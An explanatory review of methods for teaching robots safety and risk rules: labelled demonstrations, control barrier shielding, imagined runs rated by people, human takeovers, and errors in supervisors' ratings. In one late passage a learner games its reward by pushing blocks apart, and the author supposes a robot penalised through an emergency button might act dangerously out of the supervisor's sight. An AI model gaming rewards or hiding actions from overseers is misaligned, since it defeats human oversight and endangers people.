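The first experiment by Ertle and colleagues used an iron, which could start a fire if left lying still on the ironing board. The demonstrator moved the iron over the board, stood it upright, put it in its rest and sometimes left it lying flat. Software calculated the positions of the iron and the board from a video, using printed markers on both. The demonstrator wore the camera on their head because a robot would also see the scene from changing positions. Moments were labelled as risky while a key was held down, and as normal otherwise.

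For each moment, the software recorded 14 numbers. Seven described the iron relative to the board (three coordinates, three angles and a speed), and the other seven described the board relative to the iron. Three demonstrations of about two minutes each provided 3,633 moments for training, of which 724 were risky. A fourth demonstration, with 200 risky moments out of 1,100, served as the test.

In the second experiment, the demonstrator stacked objects. A narrow object could topple if it was stood upright on another object, but laying it flat was harmless. Three demonstrations provided 3,184 moments for training, 732 of them risky, and the test contained 772, 106 of them risky.

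The researchers compared a decision tree, a multilayer perceptron and a radial basis function network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label. The other two are neural networks. The multilayer perceptron is an ordinary one, and the radial basis function network compares each situation with typical examples. Recall is the share of risky moments that an algorithm detected. F1 combines recall with the share of warnings that were justified, and a perfect score is 1.

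| Algorithm, after three demonstrations | Ironing: recall | Ironing: F1 | Stacking: recall | Stacking: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function network | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Decision tree | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The decision tree missed about 30 of the 200 risky moments in the ironing test and 41 of the 106 in the stacking test. Judging by its scores, it also raised about 55 false alarms for ironing and 25 for stacking. In each task, one of the neural networks did slightly better. Ertle and colleagues still favoured trees because they performed well overall and a safety engineer can read and adjust them. Each task had only one test demonstration and the settings were tuned by hand, so the small differences in accuracy are a weak reason to prefer another method.

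More demonstrations didn't always help. The stacking tree's recall fell from 0.75 after two demonstrations to 0.61 after three. It was still only 0.63 when the researchers added the test demonstration itself to the training data. The low recall therefore probably had a cause other than too few examples, such as imprecise labels, noisy measurements or the limit on the tree's size.

These scores are calculated over moments rather than hazards, so recognising each of ten standstills half a second late lowers recall as much as missing one five-second standstill completely. Only the complete miss leaves the iron on the board without any warning.

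### Reading the ironing tree

Written as rules, the tree for the ironing task looks like this:

| Rule | Training moments | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| IF the iron moves fast enough THEN normal | 2,262 | 112 |
| ELSE IF it is in its rest THEN normal | 397 | 0 |
| ELSE IF it stands upright THEN normal | 211 | 0 |
| ELSE IF it is down on the board THEN risky | 453 | 28 |
| ELSE IF it is tilted to one side of a certain angle THEN risky | 182 | 41 |
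| ELSE normal | 128 | 46 |

The first four rules make sense, and the algorithm chose the five measurements it needed from the 14 available. An engineer can also see that most of the risky moments the tree misses are in the first row, where the iron was moving but the key was down. The demonstrator may have released the key too late.

Ertle and colleagues call the test of the tilt angle a fragment, meaning a leftover with no clear purpose. The last two rows seem to cover an iron held above the board, which ought to be harmless, yet 187 of these 310 moments had the label "risky". An engineer who wants to replace the two rows with a single "normal" should look at the video first, because the height measurement may have been unreliable.

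She would also notice that no rule uses time or heat. An iron has to be hot and stay in place for a while to start a fire, but the tree produces a warning as soon as any iron stops, hot or cold. This provides a safety margin, but it also causes false alarms whenever somebody pauses to straighten a sleeve.

The researchers set the minimum size of a branch in the ironing tree to 100 moments, or roughly ten seconds of video. This keeps the tree short enough to read, but in a safety application it also means that a hazard demonstrated for only five seconds can't get its own rule.

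### From a label to a risk value

The planner needs a number, so the engineers have to attach a risk value to the label "risky". Suppose they put the severity of a house fire at 0.8 and the probability that an iron left on the board starts one at 0.2 (both numbers are invented). The fourth rule becomes:

IF speed = LOW AND iron = on the board AND iron = not upright
THEN risk = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The tree does not give the probability that a fire would follow. Of the 453 moments under this rule, 425 (94%) had the label "risky", but this percentage only measures how often the demonstrator held down the key.

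With two labels, the risk also jumps from 0 to 0.16 at the boundary, so the planner can't distinguish a position just outside the boundary from one far away. A tree can have more labels, as in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a decision tree sorts every state into one of four risk categories. Its accuracy is perfect because an algorithm calculates each state's correct category from a complete mathematical model. A person labelling an ironing video has no such model and would have to switch between four keys while the iron moves.

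### SECURE: a boundary for each user

A rule about fire can be the same for everybody, but people differ in how close they will let a robot come with a cup of coffee. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents SECURE, a system that lets users define their own boundaries. SECURE learns from safe situations and "near-dangerous" ones. As in encircling, the near-dangerous situations have to surround the danger so that the robot can't reach it without passing through them.

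A neural network learns a function h, which should be at least 0 in safe situations and negative in near-dangerous ones. SECURE also limits how fast h may fall. In the simplest version of this condition, with time steps of length Δt and a constant k,

h(next) ≥ h(now) − k·Δt·h(now)

If k is 1 per second and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the condition allows h to fall from 0.5 to 0.45 in one step, but only from 0.1 to 0.09. The robot therefore has to slow down as it nears the boundary. If its intended action would break the condition, the software looks for a similar action that doesn't.

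The researchers first tested the learning step on a simple task with a known correct function. After training on 1,600 labelled states, the network misclassified 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe and 1.9% of the safe states as unsafe. They then had a real robot arm cut food next to a person's arm. In ten trials with SECURE, the knife never touched the person's arm, and the robot finished the task nine times. With two methods that learned only from cutting demonstrations, the knife touched the person's arm in all ten trials. Those methods had received no information about keeping away from arms, so the comparison shows that the near-dangerous examples matter.

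Twelve people then taught the robot to serve coffee. The robot replayed each person's demonstration and paused at four points, where the participant showed it safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. This took less than an hour per person. Participants rated the robot safest when it combined their own boundary with a serving motion learned from everyone's demonstrations, but with so few participants, the differences weren't statistically significant.

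Yang and colleagues report that SECURE performed well even when up to 50% of the labels were wrong, which is hard to believe. With two classes of equal size, reversing half the labels at random removes all information about which situations are dangerous. If the robot still behaved safely, something other than the labels must have been responsible.

SECURE's boundary also can't replace a risk rule. An engineer can't read it, and the size of h doesn't measure risk, because training only fixes its sign. The boundary also reflects what people feel comfortable with, so someone who is relaxed about hot oil will teach the robot to be less cautious around it.

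### Rules copied from an expert's behaviour

Labelling takes work, and existing recordings of experts usually have no risk labels. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022) extracted rules from such recordings, assuming that whatever the expert does is safe. Their rules prescribe actions, such as "if the pole leans to the right, push the cart to the right", and don't give risk values. The experts were trained computer programs playing simple simulated games.

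The software builds a decision tree that predicts the expert's action, then turns its branches into rules. It keeps only rules with high enough support and confidence. Support is the share of all recorded states to which the rule applies, and confidence is the share of those states in which the expert took the rule's action. In the main tests, the minimum was 0.005 for support and 0.95 for confidence.

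Such filters produce a short list of rules, but the support filter is dangerous. With 15,000 recorded steps, it keeps only rules that apply to more than 75 of them. An expert who avoids danger rarely gets into it, so the situations in which a rule matters most are the most likely to have too few steps.

The researchers tested the rules by letting them override a program that acted at random. The rules greatly improved the program's results at balancing a pole and also helped it land a simulated spacecraft. They did not improve its results at making a two-legged robot walk, a task that the expert itself had not mastered.

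The landing task also revealed a problem with unlabelled demonstrations. The expert tried to reach the landing pad even from far away, and the rules forced the unskilled program into the same risky manoeuvres, and it crashed. Actions alone don't show what the expert did for safety and what it did for points. Müller and colleagues suggest using only demonstrations of critical situations, but this would again require much of the planning in Ertle's first step.

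### Learning the words instead of the rules

Experts can also write the rules themselves and have software learn to recognise what the words in them refer to. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with NEUPRO, a system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*. Under one of their rules, a robot holding scissors close to a person is unsafe. People label whether each image satisfies the rule, and training adjusts how a neural network recognises "holding" and "close" until the rule's output matches the labels.

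Each part of the condition can hold to a degree, as in a fuzzy rule, but the software multiplies these degrees instead of taking the lowest. On images from seven tasks with a real robot, NEUPRO classified 92% to 100% of scenes correctly, depending on the task. Neural networks trained separately for each task, without rules, reached 79% to 98%.

NEUPRO can also explain a warning by listing the facts that met the rule's condition. But it misses a hazard if nobody has written a rule for it or if its knowledge base lacks the relevant property, so it would have the same gap with solvents as Ertle's small robot.

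### Graded risk without explicit rules

Vanc and colleagues trained a robot arm's software to produce a continuous risk score from images that people had labelled only as safe or risky. In one demonstration, the researchers slowly turned a peg away from the position the arm had learned, and the score rose with the angle. At about 30 degrees, the arm could no longer pick up the peg and the warning came on. With four training videos, the software recognised almost every fault in 35 test runs of this task.

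The main advantage of this approach is that no engineer had to define "misaligned peg" or write a rule about it. However, mistakes are harder to repair. In one run, the software lost the peg when it compressed the image, which caused a false alarm. An engineer can only fix that by adding images, retraining the system and testing it again, because there is no written rule to correct.

Physical formulas can also produce graded values. In *CRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a camera and a laser scanner to estimate four kinds of risk from an object: its movement, a possible fall, sharp edges and heat. For each kind, the software multiplies a severity by a measure of how likely the robot is to encounter that risk on its route. It then combines the results r₁ to r₄ into one score:

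risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

Machine learning supplies some of the inputs, such as the object's estimated mass, but the researchers set the formulas and weights by hand, and nobody rated how risky the scenes were.

The advantage is that the robot doesn't need to identify objects. In a simulation, it made a wider detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than a system that considered only the person. It also drove around a hole that the other system drove into. An engineer can see which of the four factors raised the score, which is impossible with the robot arm's learned score.

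The risk scores are less convincing. The software sets a factor to 0.25 when evidence for it is missing, so an object with no evidence for any of the four factors scores 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. In a test with photographs, that would put it above the average for blunt objects (0.58) and close to the average for sharp ones (0.71). In another test, the simulated robot passed the same obstacle at 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second. Its kinetic energy was 16 times as great at the higher speed, but the score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463. Zheng and colleagues tested the system only on images and in simulation, and did not compare its scores with accident data or human judgements.

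The four factors also leave gaps. The software detects heat by visible steam, smoke or flames, so it would miss an electric hotplate. Poison isn't among the factors. Even without a list of rules, somebody still has to foresee hazards in order to choose what the score includes.

### Demonstrations or ratings

Labelled demonstrations are the better choice when engineers know the hazard but not its exact boundary. Writing the ironing rule by hand would have meant converting positions and angles between the iron's frame of reference and the board's, which is easy to get wrong. Training the tree on about six and a half minutes of video produced usable limits. At the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured, a supervisor would have entered about 90 ratings in that time, compared with 3,633 labels from the demonstrations. The advantage is much smaller than the difference in counts,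 because successive moments of a video are nearly identical.

Ratings during runs are better for finding unexpected hazards, because people can only stage dangers they have already thought of. They also suit dangers that arise suddenly or that nobody should stage, such as a toddler running into the robot's path. Ratings can express degrees of risk as well.

Ertle advised using learning from demonstration for severe hazards only while the robot is in development, when engineers can check the result. Once the robot is in use, he would consider it only for tasks with minor consequences, since untrained users may not foresee the effects of their teaching.

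The two methods could work together, though nobody seems to have tested the combination. For example, a supervisor's high risk rating would show that the robot has no rule for carrying solvent past people. Engineers would then stage the scene with a bottle of water and an adult volunteer, approach from several sides and at several speeds, and fit a decision tree to find the boundary. The supervisor's later ratings would only adjust the rule's risk value.

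## Training without causing the accidents to be avoided

A robot that learns by trial and error discovers a danger by encountering it. Risk ratings reduce this problem. If a robot carries solvent past a child, the supervisor can rate the risk at 0.6 without waiting for the child to be poisoned. But the robot still has to carry the solvent past the child to get that rating. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) explains that methods for learning from human feedback usually ask people to judge what the learner has done, so the learner must enter a dangerous situation before anyone can label it.

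### Learning about a cliff by falling off it

Ertle studied how often trial and error leads to accidents, using a textbook exercise in which a simulated agent must cross a grid without entering squares that represent a cliff. Tokic and colleagues had turned the exercise into a three-phase test in 2012, and Ertle refined it. In the first phase, one square is dangerous and the shortest safe route takes 4 steps. After 500 attempts, the cliff grows and the shortest safe route takes 22 steps. After another 1,500, the only way past the cliff is through a single square, and the route takes 42 steps. This last phase lasts 3,000 attempts. The agent gets no warning of the changes, which represent hazards that a robot can't recognise, for instance because a component has failed.

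The agent loses 1 point for each step and 500 points for a fall, which ends the attempt. Reaching the goal earns it as many points as it would lose on the shortest safe route. Ertle tested two temporal-difference methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both store a value for each action in each square. Q-learning updates these values as if the agent will take the best-known action next, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if it is random.

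He combined each method with five exploration strategies. The simplest, ε-greedy, takes a random action in a fixed share of cases. Softmax also chooses at random but favours actions with higher expected rewards. VDBE explores more in squares where the agent's predictions have been wrong. VDBE-Softmax combines the previous two, and Reinforce VDBE-Softmax also adjusts its own exploration setting.

Because falling is much easier in the later phases, Ertle scored each attempt by dividing the number of falls (0 or 1) by the probability that a randomly moving agent would have fallen within the same number of steps. A fall scores 2 if that probability is 0.5, and about 1 if it is nearly 1.

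A random agent would average more than 1, although Ertle treats an average of 1 as equivalent to moving at random. Suppose the agent falls on the first step with a probability of 0.5 and on the second with a probability of 0.25. A fall on the first step scores 1/0.5 = 2, and a fall on the second scores 1/0.75 = 1.33, so these two cases alone contribute 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1.33 = 1.33 to the average. A learner that scores 1 is therefore somewhat safer than one that moves at random.

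With well-chosen settings, most combinations soon stopped falling. ε-greedy did best with no random actions. It could still learn, presumably because every step loses a point, which makes untried actions look better than tried ones. With the worst settings, ε-greedy and Softmax mostly kept exploring and falling. Reinforce VDBE-Softmax learned more slowly than the well-tuned strategies but did better than the badly tuned ones. This matters in practice because an engineer can't know the best setting for a hazard nobody has foreseen.

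Every combination entered dangerous squares several times before it behaved safely. Ertle concluded that nobody should use these methods in a safety-critical application without dealing with this problem. The agent repeats these mistakes partly because it stores a separate value for each action in each square, so it learns almost nothing about the rest of the cliff from one fall. A risk rule could cover the whole cliff after one correction if the robot can perceive what the dangerous squares have in common.

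Ertle still saw a possible use for trial and error. If a robot is already in a hazardous environment and has no strategy for it, learning is better in theory than acting at random. The robot would need a signal that its situation is bad. Ertle suggested that pressing the emergency button could also give the robot a large negative reward, but he did not test this. If the supervisor presses the button in time, the robot is penalized for approaching the hazard, before an accident happens. To correct a risk rule, the software would also need the supervisor to rate the situation afterwards.

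### Simulated accidents and imagined ones

The obvious remedy is to let the accidents happen in simulation, where they do no damage and can be repeated many times. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods committed about 2,800 and 27,500 safety violations, such as collisions, during a million steps of simulated driving. A supervisor couldn't rate nearly as many situations, since a million ratings at 14 a minute would take her nearly 1,200 hours.

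*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that chooses which behavior to show a person. The software first learns from recorded movements to predict what each action leads to. It uses this learned simulator to generate short imaginary runs, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the software generates new runs for the person to label. The agent acts in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with the predicted labels.

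ReQueST generates four kinds of runs for a person to label. The first kind is runs on which the networks disagree most, so that the labels will settle the disagreement. The second has the highest predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the networks wrongly score highly. The third has the lowest predicted reward and provides examples of danger that would otherwise be rare. The fourth differs as much as possible from the runs already labelled.

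In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started near the goal and far from the trap during training, but close to the trap in the test. ReQueST could generate imaginary positions anywhere, including inside the trap. It learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the agent never got caught. The comparison methods learned only from what the agent did from its training starting point. They recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. That isn't a typical failure rate, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that an agent starting near the goal would rarely meet the trap. A program played the part of the human supervisor.

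The method can still cause accidents at the start, because the software needs recorded movements to learn from and Reddy and colleagues used random ones. They point out that one learned simulator can be reused for many later tasks, and that recordings of careful experts could replace the random movements.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, producing 15,000 recordings to train the learned simulator. Contractors then judged 700 imaginary clips in about 10 hours. They rated how good or bad each moment was by drawing a curve between −1 and 1 with the mouse, rather than by choosing labels.

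The finished agent collected two apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times during training, even in the best case. Depending on the size of the arena, ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the contractors' mistakes caused all the remaining ones. Removing the recordings with falls did not significantly affect the agent's safety, so the software didn't need to see accidents to learn to avoid them.

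When the researchers replaced the curves with the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe", the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, but the curves provided information in every clip because they rose as the agent got closer to one. This is another reason to prefer graded risk ratings to safe/risky labels.

Nobody seems to have used imaginary runs to correct risk rules, but they would suit the purpose. The software could generate scenes that the assessor rates as safe and ask the supervisor whether she agrees. The learned simulator would only have to show a bottle of solvent and a child clearly enough for her to rate the scene. It would not have to predict that the fumes harm the child, because she already knows that. But if no recording contains a bottle of solvent, the software is unlikely to generate one.

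Rahtz and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent can interfere with its own reward. In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary learner pushed the blocks apart and received a high reward without collecting apples. ReQueST avoided this because people had marked contact with the blocks as bad before the agent could try it. Ertle's emergency button could create a similar loophole, because a robot that loses points whenever somebody presses the button might learn to do dangerous things out of the supervisor's sight.

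### Taking over before the accident

A supervisor can also let the real robot try things and take control when it goes wrong. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a delivery robot this way in a corridor with obstacles and pedestrians. A person with a joystick took over whenever necessary. The software learned to give the person's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. It spread these values to earlier situations by temporal-difference learning and used no other reward.

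Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. The researchers then ran 20 trials of each task and compared the result with a robot that only imitated a similar amount of human driving:

| Task | With takeovers | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

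This is strong evidence that takeovers can teach a real robot quickly, but weaker evidence about safety, because the robot failed one in ten trials with a walking person, either by colliding or by getting stuck. Peng and colleagues also don't report how many collisions happened during training, so it is unclear whether the supervisor usually took over in time.

In *Hu-bot* (Miras, Mocanu and Eiben, 2023), a small simulated robot first learned to approach seven green boxes in a walled arena without human help. Of 21 training runs, 11 produced a flawed robot, such as one that turned in circles or got stuck at a wall. Miras then watched these robots and corrected them with a joystick for up to 5,000 steps each, compared with 35,000 steps of learning alone.

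The help improved 7 of the 11. On average, the robots then reached 6.5 boxes, compared with 5 when the same training continued without help. The task involved no real danger, so useless turning served as a proxy for unsafe behaviour. The only helper was one of the system's developers.

Two of the difficulties that Miras and colleagues describe would also affect a risk supervisor. Random exploration confused the helper, who couldn't tell whether the robot had learned a correction or just happened to act differently, so the researchers switched exploration off. The helper also reacted to things the robot couldn't perceive, so they showed the helper the robot's camera view and added the missing information to the robot's inputs.

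Software can also take over, but it has to learn when to do so. The program in Krzysztoń's *Adaptive Supervisor* (2018) checks the actions of a simulated car at a crossing. After a collision, it labels the car's preceding actions as bad, and after a safe crossing it labels them as good. It trains a decision tree on these labels and replaces an action unless the tree rates it as good with enough certainty.

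For example, suppose the car and another vehicle are both three squares from the point where their paths cross, and both move one square per step. The tree rules out keeping the same speed. It assigns 93% certainty to braking being good and 73% to accelerating being good, so the car brakes. In an experiment with 300 crossings, which Krzysztoń repeated three times, the program halved collisions late in training. It had to learn from collisions, but a similar tree could learn from a supervisor's ratings instead. An engineer could read such a tree, although this one had about 100 nodes.

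The driving comparison by Wasif and colleagues suggests how much takeovers reduce accidents in training. Their system, RAIL, and two earlier systems with a person in the loop each had about 30 violations in 30,000 steps. The safer of the two ordinary learners had roughly a hundred times as many, mostly because it trained for a million steps. Its rate was about 2.8 violations per thousand steps, compared with about 1.0 for the systems with a person in the loop. This comparison probably understates the benefit, since learners tend to crash more at the start and the ordinary learner's rate is averaged over its much longer training.

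RAIL also calculates a risk score and adjusts the car's actions when the score exceeds 0.3. The score combines three warning signs, each scored between 0 and 1: a mismatch between planned and actual steering (r₁), a short time to collision (r₂) and unusual laser-scanner readings (r₃).

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

The weights limit even a complete steering mismatch to a score of 0.3, so it can't exceed the threshold unless another sign adds to it. An engineer might overlook this problem in a rule base. RAIL had 29.1 violations in training, compared with 29.8 and 30.1 for the two earlier systems. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between runs, so the score doesn't seem to have made training safer.

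Takeovers work only if the danger develops slowly enough for someone to react. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Once the gripper opens, it is too late to save the cup. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the lesson carries over. Ertle raised a similar objection to a 2008 proposal by Hans and colleagues, in which a robot explores freely but has a backup policy that returns it to safety. The backup policy fails if a safe-looking situation can turn directly into an accident, or if nobody knows a way out of the hazard.

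### What changes outside the simulator

The joystick study ended with a test on physical robots, using one policy that had needed help and one that hadn't. The robots approached 3% fewer boxes than in simulation with the first policy and 1% fewer with the second. This is encouraging, but the researchers had made the two settings similar. The robot's software reduced each camera image to six numbers describing the green and grey areas. Windows and people in the laboratory also looked grey, so the researchers made the walls red and used colour filters, which can't be done in a kitchen. They also had to convert the distance readings, because the real sensors used a different scale.

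Object recognition is a particular problem for risk rules. In simulation, the identity of every object is known, and Ertle's robot experiment came close to this by using boxes with printed markers. As an invented example, suppose a rule learned in simulation gives a risk of 0.12 for carrying coffee near a person, just above the limit of 0.1. In poor light, the real robot identifies the coffee with only 70% confidence, and the remaining 30% is spread over harmless objects. If the assessor multiplies the risk by the confidence, the result is 0.084 and the robot drives on. If the 30% goes to "unknown object" instead, a rule that treats such objects as lethal may stop the robot completely. Engineers can prepare for both cases by adding realistic recognition errors to the simulation before the supervisor starts rating.

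The supervisor may also rate a simulated scene differently from a real one. No published study seems to have compared a supervisor's ratings of the same scenes in both settings. She might be more lenient on a screen, where a hot pan gives off no heat and nobody can get hurt. The contractors who explored the simulated arena were supposed to avoid the edge but sometimes fell off, and Rahtz and colleagues suggest that incentives could make people more careful. She might instead be stricter on a screen, if a real robot's slow, steady movements help her see that a situation is under control. A simple check would be to have her rate 30 harmless laboratory scenes and simulated copies of them, in random order and several days apart.

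The robot cannot detect some differences, like the one between the closed bottle of solvent and the open bucket. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with differences that the simulator's description of the world leaves out. Its method learns to predict which situations are blind spots, allowing for imprecise feedback and for the contradictory feedback these differences cause. It predicted blind spots better than the comparison methods, and the learner could then avoid serious mistakes while asking for help much less often.

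The type of feedback affects which blind spots the software can find. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* compares demonstrations with corrections and concludes that each has its own bias. Demonstrations may contain few dangerous situations. Corrections focus on the robot's actual mistakes, but the robot has to start making a mistake before anyone can correct it. Either way, the prediction only shows where the simulator is inadequate, and an engineer still has to find and add the missing feature.

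### Three stages and the evidence for moving on

Engineers could train the robot first in simulation, then in the laboratory and finally in the home. The procedure proposed below combines the methods above, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Stage | Conditions | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Random actions allowed, recognition errors added | New runs, including some with simulated people who provoke accidents, reveal no more missed hazards |
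| Laboratory | Slow robot, harmless substitutes, no random actions | Ratings match those from the simulation or engineers can explain the difference, and takeovers work in time |
| Supervised operation | Real home, supervisor present, software may raise risk values but not lower them | Enough varied use without a missed hazard to pass a statistical test |

In the laboratory, engineers can test the recognition module with a solvent bottle filled with water, and the supervisor can rate the scene as if the solvent were real. Engineers should also measure how long she needs to take over. If she needs 1.5 seconds and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, it travels 0.75 metres before she has control. The robot must therefore stay at least 0.75 metres plus its braking distance from anything dangerous.

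A fall in takeovers isn't enough evidence to move to the next stage. The robot may have become safer, but the supervisor may also have become less attentive, or the week may have been uneventful. In Ertle's cliff experiment, one badly tuned combination seemed to have settled but began to unlearn after about 200 attempts. Engineers should therefore stop updating the rules before they collect the final evidence for a stage, and replay a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened.

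Because risk values can't be lowered during supervised operation, a mistaken rating can make the robot too cautious but can't remove a protection. However, false alarms accumulate until an engineer reviews them. If the robot refuses to carry soup to the table after one bad rating, the household has to wait for that review.

Engineers should return the affected rule to the first stage when a new kind of hazard appears. Suppose the robot carries a bottle of lighter fluid towards a barbecue, and the supervisor takes over. The software can immediately raise the risk for that combination, so the robot keeps away from the barbecue for now. Engineers then add the barbecue to the simulation, let the supervisor rate it at different distances, and check what else the changed rule forbids. After a laboratory test with water in the bottle and a cold grill, they can release the rule for use in the home.

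## When the supervisor's ratings are wrong

A supervisor can overlook a hazard, misjudge how likely it is, get tired or change her standards during a session. Random errors largely cancel out over many ratings, but if she consistently errs in the same direction, more ratings only make the rule base reproduce her bias more exactly.

Few researchers have measured these errors in people who rate the risk of a robot's actions. Most of the evidence comes from radiologists, baggage screeners, essay markers and people who train robots, so it is a better guide to which errors to expect than to how large they will be.

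### Hazards the supervisor doesn't see

If a supervisor doesn't notice that the robot is holding solvent, she enters 0 or nothing, and the log looks the same as after a harmless run. People are more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets that appear in at most one trial in ten, and that miss rates can reach 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when these are rare, and driving is probably the most similar of these tasks to watching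 a robot.

An engineer can estimate how often the supervisor misses hazards by planting recorded scenes with a known hazard among the ordinary ones. If she misses 6 of 30 planted hazards, she probably misses about a fifth of similar real ones. Reducing the misses is harder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each scan. For severe hazards, it therefore seems worth paying a second supervisor to rate the same runs independently.

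A missing rating may also mean the supervisor had no time to enter one. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, analysed a similar problem with demonstrations. Someone who struggles with a joystick may spill coffee every time she shows a robot how to carry a cup. If the robot assumes she could have made any movement, it concludes she wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates a person's abilities learns the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. This is another reason for software to leave a moment unrated instead of recording it as safe.

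### Misjudged small probabilities

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a model of how people make risky choices. It comes from behavioural economics and is called cumulative prospect theory. In this model, people act as if a probability p had the value

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, nothing changes. With δ = 0.7, a value chosen here for illustration, 5% counts as 11% and 95% counts as only 86%. A second formula changes the outcomes: a gain of R counts as R^α, and a loss of L counts as −λL^β. If λ is greater than 1, losses weigh more heavily than gains.

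A supervisor with these tendencies could err in both directions. Suppose a robot carries drain cleaner past a child, with severity 1 and a true probability of 0.05. The risk is 0.05, below the 0.1 limit on Ertle's small robot. If the supervisor treats 5% as 11%, she enters 0.11 and causes a false alarm. Now suppose a slight burn has severity 0.11 and probability 0.95. The true risk is 0.1045, which is above the limit, but if she treats 95% as about 85%, she enters 0.094 and the robot misses the hazard.

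Kwon and colleagues tested the model on choices. They asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car while the traffic light ahead was yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most people chose to stop whether the chance of a red light was 95% or 5%, although accelerating was better on average at 5%. The usual model, in which people mostly pick the best option but make random mistakes, predicted the choices well at 95% but badly at 5%, while prospect theory predicted them well at both.

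In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. They could build a stable tower for 20 points or an unstable one that was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower. Ten others built towers in the laboratory and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. A robot that expected this choice got in their way less, so the team finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The researchers counted the shorter distance as an improvement in safety, but distance is a loose measure of safety.

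Preferring the stable tower was a minor mistake, because the unstable tower was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, only one more than the stable one. When the options in the driving survey were far apart in value, people chose the better one 93% of the time. For risk ratings, this suggests that distorted probabilities matter mostly near the robot's limit, where a small error changes what the robot does.

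An engineer could detect the distortion by including scenes whose accident probability is known from experiments. If the supervisor's estimates are too high for unlikely harms and too low for nearly certain ones, the engineer could fit δ to her answers and reverse the formula. Nobody seems to have tried this with risk ratings. The study covered people's choices, and people may distort probabilities differently when they state a number. Kwon and colleagues also warn that with little data, the extra parameters may fit chance patterns.

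### A scale that drifts during a session

A supervisor who has just watched a robot handle knives for ten minutes may find hot coffee harmless and rate it 0.02, although she would have rated it 0.08 at the start. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* calls this a contrast effect. It also describes the opposite, an assimilation effect, in which a rating moves towards the previous ones, so the coffee would be rated too high after the knives.

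The scale can also shift because dangerous scenes become rarer, which should happen as the robot learns. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that when targets are rare, people sometimes become reluctant to call anything a target and sometimes start to include doubtful cases. Which of these happens can depend on whether they find out after each answer if it was right. A risk supervisor seldom finds out, because most situations that she calls dangerous end without an accident.

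An engineer can detect drift by having the supervisor rate the same scenes again later. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes an experiment in which people rated each shape twice for how elliptical it was. The difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.92 when the shapes came in the same order and 1.03 when the order changed. Changing the order therefore increased the variance by only about a quarter. Since ratings vary even when the order stays the same, one changed rating does not prove drift, and an engineer should look for a shift across many repeated scenes.

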